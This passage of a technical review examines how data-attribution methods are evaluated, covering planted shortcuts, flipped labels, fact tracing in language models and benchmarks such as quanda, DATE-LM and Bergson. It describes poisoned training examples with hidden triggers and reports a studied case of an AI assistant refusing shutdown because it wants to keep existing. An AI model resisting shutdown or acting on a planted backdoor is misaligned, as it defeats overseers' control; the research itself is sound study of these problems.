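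A method may even score low on flipped labels by design. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score a set of training examples by how much the model's uncertainty about a test input, measured by entropy, rises when the set is removed. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, the entropy is about 0.33. If removing the set makes both 0.5, the entropy rises to about 0.69, so the set's score is about 0.37. They designed this score to credit examples for resolving uncertainty and not for label noise, so failing to rank flipped labels first wouldn't count against a method with that aim. They report competitive results in retrieving known right examples and in predicting the effects of removal.

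### Foreign data and poisoned data

In a mixed-data test, the experimenter adds a small set of images from a different source and gives them all the same label from the main data set. In one case, the added images were zeros labelled "airplane". When the network calls a new zero an airplane, the explanation should show the added zeros, but standard estimators failed to find them.

A simpler program could succeed at this without using the network. Zeros look much more like other zeros than like photographs of frogs and airplanes, so a search by pixel distance would easily find them. The test can therefore expose a method that misses an obvious cause, but a good score is weak evidence that the method reflects the network. A pixel search would have more trouble with a small shortcut, such as a yellow square in the corner of a dog photograph, because the closest images would probably show similar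 scenes without the square.

Poisoned examples are ones that an attacker adds to the training data to make a model give a particular answer, often only for inputs that contain a hidden trigger. In an experiment, the researcher adds the poisoned examples and tests whether the method can trace the manipulated answer back to them. Karthikeyan and Søgaard recommend this type of test over leave-one-out retraining. It also matches a practical task, since somebody who discovers a manipulated answer wants to find and delete the examples behind it. Recall matters more than precision for this task, because the poisoned examples that the method misses may be enough to produce the same answer.

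### Known images for generators

A similar design works for programs that generate images. An experimenter can take a generator already trained on millions of pictures and train it a little more on five photographs of one cat, so that it can draw that cat in new scenes. The experimenter then mixes the five photographs with many others and checks whether a method ranks those five first for the new pictures. As a control, the experimenter gives the same instructions to the original generator, which shouldn't be able to draw this cat.

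The five photographs explain why the picture shows this cat, but they don't explain everything else in it. If the picture shows the cat on a beach, the beach comes from pictures in the original training data, so a method that ranks a beach photograph highly may be right. The experimenter knows only that the five photographs belong on the list, so they can't treat every other photograph on it as a mistake.

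A search for similar images might also find the five photographs, since they show the same cat. Using this search as a baseline would show how much an attribution method adds.

### The quanda comparison

Running several of these tests is difficult in practice because each needs its own altered data and its own trained model. The software from Bareeva and colleagues alters the data, trains the model, produces the explanations and scores them. It also offers altered data and trained models for download, so different researchers can test their methods under the same conditions.

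The software sorts its metrics into three families:

| Family | What decides the score | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Outputs of retrained models | Linear datamodeling score |
| Downstream task | Success at a job | Class and subclass detection, mislabelled examples, shortcuts |
| Heuristic | A property that a good method should have | Mixed data sets, model randomization, top-k cardinality |

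Top-k cardinality is the number of different training examples that appear across the top-k lists of all test inputs, divided by the largest number possible. It is a version of the count that Barshan and colleagues used to detect recurring examples.

Bareeva and colleagues use "ground truth" only for retraining, although the shortcut and mixed-data tests also have a right answer that doesn't depend on the method. They put the shortcut test in the second family and the mixed-data test in the third, even though both work in much the same way, with scores based on how high the planted examples rank for test inputs that trigger the planted habit.

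To demonstrate the software, Bareeva and colleagues altered Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes with 500 training images each. They made two versions:

- In the first, they merged all breeds of cat into one class and all breeds of dog into another, for the subclass test. They added a yellow box to 20% of the pomegranate images as a shortcut, and mixed in 200 sketches of pandas labelled "basketball".
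- In the second, they gave 30% of the images a wrong label.

The experiment trained a network for ten passes through each version of the training set and compared representer points, an influence function, TracIn, TRAK and random scores. In the shortcut test, the yellow box appears on about 100 of 100,000 images, so random scores would have an average precision of about 0.001.

In this comparison, TRAK used one trained model instead of several, and the influence function and TracIn used only the last layer to save time. Bareeva and colleagues say that both restrictions made the attributions worse. A low score for TRAK or TracIn here therefore applies only to the restricted version, and the full method could do better.

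The two versions of the data also produced different networks. The one for the mislabelling test classified 43% of images correctly and the other 56%, so when a method does well on flipped labels and badly on the yellow box, part of the difference may come from the network. Both networks were also pretrained on ImageNet, the source of Tiny ImageNet's photographs. They had probably been trained on many of the mislabelled photographs with the correct labels, which could make the wrong labels easier to detect than in a network trained from scratch.

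Quanda has grown since then, and its current documentation lists ready-made tests for MNIST, CIFAR-10, a collection of animal photographs, the QNLI text task and the language model GPT-2. The shortcut tests among these cover only images, and the GPT-2 tests include tracing facts in the model's output back to training texts. The scores don't share a scale, so an average across all the metrics would mean little. For example, the best value in the randomization test is 0, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance in the flipped-label test but excellent in the test with a rare shortcut.

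### Planted faults and human users

Planted faults can also test whether an explanation helps people find a problem. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) tested heatmaps this way, using a network trained to tell birds from dogs with 10% of the training labels flipped. The researchers compared this network's heatmaps for individual training images with those from a network that had learned the correct label. The heatmaps were very similar, scoring between 0.73 and 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical, so they gave hardly any sign of the wrong label. In the accompanying user study, participants relied on the predicted labels instead of the heatmaps.

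People who see retrieved training examples might also judge the network's answer from the input alone. If the network calls a dog a pomegranate and the examples are three pomegranates labelled "pomegranate", a participant can tell that the answer is wrong just by looking at the dog. To find out whether the examples help, an experimenter has to ask participants what caused the mistake and compare their answers with those of people who saw randomly chosen pomegranates.

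A method could do very well in the ranking test and still fail this one. Every photograph it shows might be altered, but if the alteration is a slight blur, people may see only three ordinary pomegranates. The ranking test is also easier because it uses only test images that carry the mark, whereas someone checking a real model doesn't know that there is a mark and may never look at an image that has it. High recall shows that a method can trace a known fault to its source, which is easier than helping someone discover an unknown one.

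### How artificial the tests are

Hammoudeh and Lowd object that mislabelling experiments are contrived and that specialised tools can already find wrong labels. Their survey notes that wrong labels occur even in well-known, carefully curated data sets, but randomly flipped labels imitate these errors poorly. A person labelling photographs is more likely to confuse a wolf with a husky than a ship with a frog, and the confusion between wolf and husky is harder to detect.

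*Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024) surveys specialised detectors and compares them on a benchmark. According to the survey, experimenters often use random label flips because they are easy to add to clean data. The benchmark also includes data sets that were labelled by automatic rules and for which the correct labels are known. The errors in these sets follow the patterns of the rules. Anyone who recommends an attribution method for cleaning data should show that it beats the specialised detectors on errors like these, or at least beats sorting examples by loss.

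The objection is weaker when researchers use flipped labels to check the scores rather than to promote a cleaning tool. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) uses the test in place of leave-one-out retraining where retraining would take too long, and stresses that its method wasn't designed to find wrong labels. But self-influence concerns an example's effect on itself, so success with flipped labels guarantees little about the examples displayed for a test image, as the influence function's scores of 0.991 and 0.000 on the same digits show.

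Planted causes are also stronger and more consistent than natural ones. The yellow box is presumably much the same in every image, whereas sofas differ in colour, shape and position, and some cats sit on carpets. Flipped labels can also be easy to separate from correct ones. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) flipped 20% of the labels and measured each example's influence by training the finished model further without it. On one data set, the values for flipped and correct examples hardly overlapped. A method that succeeds under such conditions may still miss a subtle cause.

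However, a stronger cause isn't always easier to find. The standard estimators missed the zeros because of the low-loss penalty. A method's failure on a strong, confirmed cause is therefore informative, but it doesn't prove that the method would fail on a weaker one.

### Influential examples outside the planted set

Suppose the network classifies a dog with a yellow box as a pomegranate. It learned the shortcut from the 100 pomegranate images with the box, but the 400 without it may also have influenced the prediction, for instance if the dog is reddish and round. A method that ranks one of these 400 second loses precision, even though its ranking may be correct. Retraining the network without the highest-ranked of the 400 would show whether they influenced the prediction.

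Not every planted example has to matter either. If 50 images with the box are enough to teach the shortcut, removing any one of the 100 makes no difference, as with the near copies of the cat photograph. A method that predicted leave-one-out effects perfectly would then give each of them a score of zero and fail the test. In a test with planted causes, the experimenter knows which group of examples is the right answer, but usually doesn't know which of them contributed most.

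Recall at a large k is easier to interpret than the exact order at the top. A method that ranks 90 of the 100 marked images in its top 500 has clearly detected the group. But if its top three are two marked images and an unmarked pomegranate, we can't tell without retraining whether the pomegranate is a mistake.

### An answer that expectations can't move

Despite these limits, planted causes are a better test than visual inspection because the experimenter lists the right answers before any method runs, so no one can later reinterpret a failed row as a success. Planted causes also expose wrong answers that look plausible. A viewer might accept three brown dogs as the training images most relevant to the misclassified dog, but the test counts them as misses because they don't have the box.

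Researchers' expectations can still influence which settings they choose and report. The experiments described here flip between 10% and 30% of the labels, and some rank the examples by self-influence while others add up scores across test images. An author who tries several combinations and reports only the best one is again selecting favourable results. Choosing the settings in advance prevents this, as does reporting the spread over several training runs.

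Varying the strength of the cause would make the test more informative. An experimenter could put the yellow box on 20% of the pomegranates, then 5%, then 1%, confirming each time that the network still relies on the box. Two methods that both find the box at 20% might differ at 1%, where only five of the 100,000 images have it. The 1% case is also closer to what someone looking for a natural cause would face.

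## Tracing the outputs of language models

An experimenter who pastes a yellow box into 100 photographs knows the right answers, but nobody knows them for an ordinary sentence written by a language model, because nobody has read all of its training data. English C4, a collection of web pages, contains 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages, and newer models learn from trillions of tokens. Retraining is also mostly unaffordable. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) points out that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, is expensive to do even once, whereas the LDS takes hundreds of training runs.

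Explanations are also more convincing when the training examples are text rather than images. Suppose a model completes "Carleton College is located in the following country:" with "USA", and the explanation is a web page about Carleton College in Minnesota, USA. The model may have learned the fact from any of a thousand other pages, or inferred the country from the English name. But the page looks like the cause because it contains the answer, whereas a retrieved photograph of a cat only resembles the test photograph.

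*OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that takes the output of a model from the OLMo family, finds stretches that occur word for word in the model's training data, and shows the user the documents that contain them. Its developers suggest using it to check facts and to explore hallucination and creativity. The tool doesn't estimate causes, so a match proves that the training data contained those words, but not that the model would have written anything different without the document.

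### Reading the highest-scoring passages

In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model previously studied this way had 300 million. They based several conclusions in their paper, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, on reading the passages with the highest influence scores.

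In one example from Grosse and colleagues, a person asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refuses, saying it would like to continue existing and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 training passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with this conversation but otherwise had little to do with it. One was about Anglican bishops in the American colonies. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage came from a science-fiction story in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. Another described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. The researchers see a common theme in the larger model's passages, the desire to go on living or operating, and conclude that larger models generalise at a more abstract level.

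This is visual inspection applied to text. The theme is present in the passages, but the researchers knew the conversation when they read them, and a story about a man in danger would fit many themes. The evidence would be stronger if readers who hadn't seen the conversation could match the passages to it rather than to several others. The contrast between the two models is more informative than either list alone, because the same method produced both. However, the researchers searched only a fraction of the pretraining data, and they computed the scores for pretrained models although the assistant had also been fine-tuned.

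Grosse and colleagues also found that EK-FAC, their fast approximation of the inverse Hessian, matched the PBRF about as well as a much slower established method did. This comparison mainly checks the program's calculations, and they say they didn't test how well the PBRF captures what happens during training.

The scores had a heavy tail, with a few passages far above the rest, but the total influence was spread over many. An explanation that shows only three passages therefore omits most of the influence the method detects.

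A passage's influence also depended on word order, and was significant only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. For a prompt about the capital of France, "The capital of France is Paris" could score highly, while "Paris is the capital of France" would score close to zero, even though a reader would accept either as an explanation. The difference makes sense for a model that learns to predict the next word, but testing whether the effects differ as much as the scores would require training on each version.

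Later tests were less encouraging. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They blame errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, fine-tuning runs that may not have converged and, more fundamentally, the fact that a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour.

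### Fact tracing

*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) proposed a test that a program can score. Fact tracing means finding the training examples that taught a model a fact it states. The researchers fine-tuned mT5, a pretrained language model, on Wikipedia sentences with one name missing. They tested the attribution methods on facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning but correct after it. For each fact, they counted the training sentences that express it as the right answers.

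They scored each method by recall at 10 and by mean reciprocal rank, or MRR. For each query q in a set Q, MRR takes the rank of the first right passage, divides 1 by it, and averages the results:

- MRR = (1/|Q|) Σ 1/rank_q

Suppose the first correct passage for each of three queries is ranked 1, 4 and 10. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is (1 + 0.25 + 0.1)/3 = 0.45. Moving the last passage from rank 10 to rank 5 would raise the MRR only to 0.48, but moving the second from rank 4 to rank 1 would raise it to 0.70. MRR therefore suits systems that show one passage, and it ignores any correct passages after the first.

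As a baseline, Akyürek and colleagues used BM25, a standard formula for searching documents by the words they share with a query:

- BM25 = Σ idf(w) × f(w)(k₁ + 1) / (f(w) + k₁(1 − b + b × length/average length)), summed over the words w in the query

Here f(w) is how often the word w occurs in the passage, idf(w) is higher for rarer words, and k₁ and b are constants. "Carleton" counts for much more than "located", and each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. BM25 doesn't use the model's parameters, so it is the text equivalent of the pixel search for photographs.

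Computing gradients for every sentence would have taken too long, so the researchers had the attribution methods rank a short list for each fact. Each list contained all the correct sentences, BM25's top 100, 100 sentences with the same answer and 100 random ones. Leaving out the other sentences can raise a method's MRR but not lower it, so the attribution methods' figures are upper limits, while BM25's are exact.

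| Method, using the fine-tuned model | MRR, real facts | MRR, invented facts |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (doesn't use the model) | 0.776 | 0.877 |
| TracIn with gradient cosine | 0.486 | 1.000 |
| Representation similarity | 0.643 | 0.996 |
| Any sentence with the same answer | 0.145 | 0.365 |

On real facts, BM25 scored highest even though the short lists favoured the other methods. TracIn's score rose to 0.624 with checkpoints from pretraining, and adding its scores to those for representation similarity gave 0.677, still below BM25. Akyürek and colleagues suspect that TracIn is limited by saturation, which works like the low-loss penalty, because a model's gradient on a fact is close to zero once it has learned that fact. They also found that the best representations came from the network's first layer, so much of representation similarity's success may come from matching words.

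The invented facts removed some of BM25's advantage. They linked made-up entities that appeared under several names, such as "4-entity" and "entity-IV", in sentences with varied wording. No model could have learned these facts beforehand or inferred them from other facts. On these facts, 99.5% of the sentences in TracIn's top ten were right, compared with 52% for BM25.

But TracIn's perfect MRR is an upper limit, because TracIn searched only a short list. When Chang and colleagues later repeated the real-fact test with TRAK, its MRR fell from 0.401 with 300 wrong sentences per fact to 0.001 in a search of all 19.6 million sentences. A full search might erase TracIn's lead on invented facts, though BM25 would still lead on real ones.

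The ground truth is also better for the invented facts than for the real ones. mT5's pretraining data included all of Wikipedia, so the sentences used for fine-tuning may have added little to what the model had already partly learned. A model can also infer that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that mentions only Honolulu, but the test wouldn't count that sentence as a right answer.

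### Stating a fact and changing the model

Chang and colleagues tested how often the passages that state a fact are also the ones that affect the model. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on C4 and searched all 365 million passages for each of 5,415 facts. Their method, TrackStar, is a gradient cosine with several corrections. It divides each entry of a gradient by that entry's typical size, compresses the gradients (which still took up 87 terabytes), and gives less weight to directions that all questions of the same form share.

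They measured support with MRR and recall at 10, defined here as the share of facts with at least one supporting passage in the top ten retrieved. To measure influence, they ran the tail-patch test on each of the top ten passages separately and averaged the changes in the right answer's probability.

| Method | MRR | Recall at 10 | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
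| Gecko (a separate text-similarity model) | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer two and a half times as much as BM25's did. In a related test on Wikipedia sentences, the sentences known to be correct raised that probability by 0.52%, while the sentences TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90%.

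This doesn't prove that supporting passages matter little. TrackStar selects the passages with the largest estimated effects from a huge collection, while nobody selected the known right sentences for their effect. The tail-patch test also favours gradient methods, because it measures the effect of one more training step, which is almost what their scores estimate. If the model learned a fact from a passage early in training, one more step on that passage may have no effect on the finished model, however important the passage was at the time. Chang and colleagues chose this test because removing passages and repeating pretraining would have taken too much compute.

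This advantage isn't guaranteed, though. The plain gradient dot product most directly estimates the effect of one training step, yet it did worst, partly because it often retrieved long, irrelevant passages with large gradients. Chang and colleagues were somewhat surprised that normalising the gradients improved even the tail-patch results, and concluded that normalisation removes noise.

Many of TrackStar's passages didn't state the fact but had some connection to it. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different man called Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have guessed the city from the name. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. Other results look like errors in the method. For example, the top passage for the city where Cadillac was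 founded was a podcast about games and comics.

For facts that C4 mentions between 100 and 1,000 times, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40% at least partly matched one of the names in it. The share that stated the fact grew with model size and the amount of training. Chang and colleagues suggest that more capable models rely more on passages that state the facts. Alternatively, gradient scores might be more accurate for better models, which would produce the same trend.

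A passage that supports an answer is enough to check it, even if the model learned nothing from that passage, but correcting a wrong answer requires knowing what caused it. The model in this study answered that *Présent* is in English, when the right answer was French. One of the top passages for this mistake repeated a multilingual website's notice that an entry was available only in English and other languages. The passage is useless for fact-checking, but it could have made "English" a more likely answer to questions about languages. Its high rank could also be noise, since repetition can inflate a passage's score. Removing similar passages before training would help show whether they caused the mistake.

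A passage that supports an answer marked wrong can also show that the question had more than one correct answer. For example, the model answered that Ricky Gervais works as an actor when the expected answer was "comedian", and TrackStar retrieved a page that described him as both. Of 1,592 answers marked wrong, 28.5% had a supporting passage in the top ten, and many of these answers were correct alternatives.

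### DATE-LM's first two tasks

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares attribution methods with simpler baselines on three tasks: choosing training data, filtering out harmful examples and tracing facts. The methods include LESS, a gradient cosine with corrections similar to TrackStar's, and DataInf, a faster approximation of influence functions.

In the first task, each method selects 100,000 of a million web documents as data for further training of a one-billion-parameter model. The attribution scores estimate how much each document would help with a separate set of reference texts. The table gives the model's average result on seven standard tests, starting from two stages of pretraining. MATES uses a small model to predict how much each document will help, and EDU is a classifier that rates how educational a document is.

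| Selection method | From step 10,000 | From step 30,000 | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.73 | 49.83 | 1 |
| BM25 | 47.49 | 50.26 | 1 |
| Representation similarity | 47.54 | 50.23 | 4.3 |
| Gradient cosine | 47.56 | 50.26 | 11 |
| MATES | 47.76 | 50.13 | 1.13 |
| EDU | 47.73 | 50.63 | 1.07 |

Every method beat random selection, but the gradient cosine took eleven times the computation to do about as well as BM25. Repeating a run with a different seed changed the average by up to 0.1, so several of the differences between methods are too small to distinguish from random variation.

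Attribution performed worse when the methods selected 10,000 of 200,000 examples for fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model. MMLU tests general knowledge, GSM8K tests mathematics, and BBH tests reasoning.

| Selection method | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average of three | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 |
| BM25 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 |
| Representation similarity | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 |
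| Weighted representation similarity | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 |
| Gradient cosine | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |

Both gradient methods did slightly worse than random selection on all three tests. However, the three random selections ranged from 59.4 to 60.9 on MMLU, so this is weak evidence that the gradient methods do harm.

In the filtering task, Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 harmful conversations among 10,000 harmless ones. Each method ranked the training examples by their scores for other harmful conversations, and the researchers used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how high the hidden ones ranked. In a harder version, they added 66 to 121 distractors, which are conversations where somebody makes a harmful request and the model refuses. These resemble the harmful conversations in topic and style but teach the model to behave well.

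The table shows the area without distractors and then with them, averaged over three sources of harmful conversations.

| Method | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.672 → 0.498 | 0.759 → 0.597 | 0.989 → 0.585 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.522 → 0.326 | 0.550 → 0.302 | 0.371 → 0.234 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.584 → 0.466 | 0.686 → 0.510 | 0.567 → 0.442 |
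| LESS | 0.704 → 0.515 | 0.695 → 0.481 | 0.627 → 0.372 |
| DataInf | 0.563 → 0.328 | 0.552 → 0.304 | – |
| EK-FAC | 0.571 → 0.313 | 0.609 → 0.334 | – |

The distractors lowered every score in the table, and many of them appeared among the top 100 examples. The score of WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise harmful text, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. Such a classifier is the better tool for cleaning a data set. The result also matters for explanations, because a method that retrieves refusals to explain a harmful answer has found examples on the same topic that probably made the model less likely to give that answer.

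An explanation has to account for what a model actually wrote, but this test used prepared harmful answers. When the researchers used Pythia's own harmful answers instead, the five gradient-based methods did much worse. On one source of data, their scores fell from nearly 1 to between 0.002 and 0.007, about what a random ranking would get. Jiao and colleagues attribute this to noise in the gradients of the model's own answers.

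They also removed the 30 highest-ranked examples, retrained, and had GPT-4o grade how harmful the new models' answers were. On the Llama 8B model, representation similarity had been nearly perfect at finding the harmful examples, yet removing LESS's choices produced a safer model on all three sources. But the measurements look noisy. On the ToxicChat data, 22.7% of answers got the worst grade after the researchers removed LESS's 30 examples, compared with 32.0% for a model trained without any of the 97 harmful examples.

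### Facts with the wrong answers

For the fact-tracing task, Jiao and colleagues wanted to prevent methods from succeeding by matching words. They chose a name, such as Italy, and replaced it with a related but wrong one, such as Canada, in half of the training facts that had it as the answer. They call this semi-synthetic paraphrasing in their introduction, though it changes the answers rather than the wording. The model might learn that the cheese caciocavallo comes from Canada, and then give "Canada" as the place where the Italian Pietro Ferrero died. The right training examples for that answer are those in which Canada replaced Italy.

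This test resembles planted shortcuts more than the original form of fact tracing, since the training examples teach the model to replace one name with another and don't state the answer to the question. Jiao and colleagues confirmed that the models learned to make this replacement. The largest model gave the planted wrong answers to 43.6% of held-out questions, compared with 1.9% without the altered examples. The researchers traced only answers that a model gave in all five attempts.

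The table gives MRR, followed by recall at 50 as a percentage.

| Method | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.771, 30.5% | 0.683, 23.6% | 0.826, 31.3% |
| Representation similarity | 0.790, 37.6% | 0.758, 55.2% | 0.965, 62.5% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.768, 46.6% | 0.786, 46.5% | 0.303, 22.6% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.836, 49.3% | 0.839, 58.4% | 0.970, 62.6% |
| LESS | 0.772, 50.0% | 0.807, 57.3% | 0.991, 49.1% |
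| DataInf | 0.765, 47.2% | 0.785, 47.5% | – |
| EK-FAC | 0.766, 46.5% | 0.881, 48.5% | – |

Jiao and colleagues write that attribution consistently beat the baselines, but on the largest model, representation similarity practically tied with the gradient cosine, and the gradient dot product did worse than BM25. BM25's MRR also remained high, so the change can't have removed every useful clue in the words. The training set has about 60 altered examples for each name, which makes it fairly easy to rank one of them near the top.

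Retraining revealed differences between methods that the table shows as equal. When the researchers removed the ten examples per name that gradient cosine ranked highest, the largest model gave the planted answer to 1.0% of the questions. The figure was 20.2% with representation similarity and 23.0% with LESS, which had the highest MRR. A method can evidently find examples of the right kind without finding the ones that have the most effect.

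They found a similar contrast when they repeated the older test with real facts. BM25 again retrieved the supporting sentences best, with an MRR of 0.850 for the largest model, while LESS scored only 0.010. Yet when they removed each method's top ten examples and retrained, the model still got 39% of the facts right without BM25's choices and only 29% without LESS's. They don't report a control with random examples removed for either retraining experiment. Some of the drop would probably have happened anyway, because they had picked questions that one trained model always answered the same way.

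No method was best at every task. Cosines generally did better than dot products, as in Hanawa and colleagues' class tests, but the best cosine varied with the task and the model. Baselines that don't estimate influence matched or beat attribution methods at selecting and filtering training data. Attribution methods had their clearest advantage when the task was to find the cause of a planted answer.

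### Two checks in Bergson

The Bergson software (Quirke et al., 2026) has two built-in tests for attribution scores. One computes the LDS by comparing the scores with hundreds of retrained models. The other, for models too large to retrain that often, provides a set of synthetic facts and measures recall at k and MRR for training examples that logically imply each fact.

Quirke and colleagues describe the second test as a proxy, and the results of Chang and colleagues show that a method can be good at retrieving text that implies a fact but poor at finding text that changes the model. Synthetic facts reduce this problem, because a model can only have learned an invented fact from the text that states it. However, if fifty sentences state the same invented fact, they can't all have contributed equally, and recall doesn't show whether a method ranks the most effective ones first. Any such test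 should include BM25, since a method that can't beat it may only be matching words.

The paper reports LDS results for GPT-2 but no recall results, so it isn't clear whether the two tests would rank methods in the same order. TrackStar had the lowest LDS of the four methods on GPT-2, although in the other study it was the best gradient method at finding supporting passages in C4. The two studies used different models, data and settings, but running both tests on the same small model would show how well recall can substitute for retraining.

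### Language models as graders

C4 has no labels showing which passages state which facts, so Chang and colleagues used a language model to grade them. The model took three sentences at a time and estimated whether they implied the fact, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as support. People then checked 100 passages that the model had accepted and 100 that it had rejected, without knowing which were which. They found 13% false positives and 11% false negatives. Just over half of the errors were borderline cases, in which a passage suggested the fact without strictly implying it. Errors matter most at the top of a ranking, where one wrongly accepted passage can raise the reciprocal rank for a query from 0.1 to 1.

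This use of a grader is reasonable because people can check from the passage alone whether it states that Carleton College is in the USA. But a grader given only the passage and the model's answer has no information about whether the passage caused the answer, which depends on the model's training. If researchers ask the grader which passages best explain the answer, they are measuring plausibility again, with a language model in place of the human reader.

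A grader solves some of the problems of visual inspection, because it can rate thousands of randomly chosen cases and researchers can hide which method retrieved each passage. But it can apply the same mistaken standard to every case. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, a grader that looked for good explanations would probably have preferred BM25's passages, which usually stated the fact, to TrackStar's, which changed the model more.

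Bergson uses a grader at a different point, to define what needs explaining rather than to judge the retrieved examples. Some behaviours have no single correct text from which to compute a loss. For these, the researcher has the model write several answers, and a language model scores how strongly each one shows the behaviour. Bergson turns these scores into a gradient and searches for training examples that encouraged the high-scoring answers. Quirke and colleagues report that four of them and another researcher used this procedure in 2025 to trace emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model behave badly in general. Filtering out the examples it found reduced the bad behaviour about as much as filtering with WildGuard, and sometimes more. This result is evidence about causes because it comes from changing the training data.

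Researchers who want a language model to rate retrieved passages could also give it passages that the model under study never saw in training, such as web pages written after its training data were collected. These pages can't have influenced the answer. If the grader rates them as highly as the retrieved passages, its ratings show only that the passages support the answer, not where the model under study learned it.
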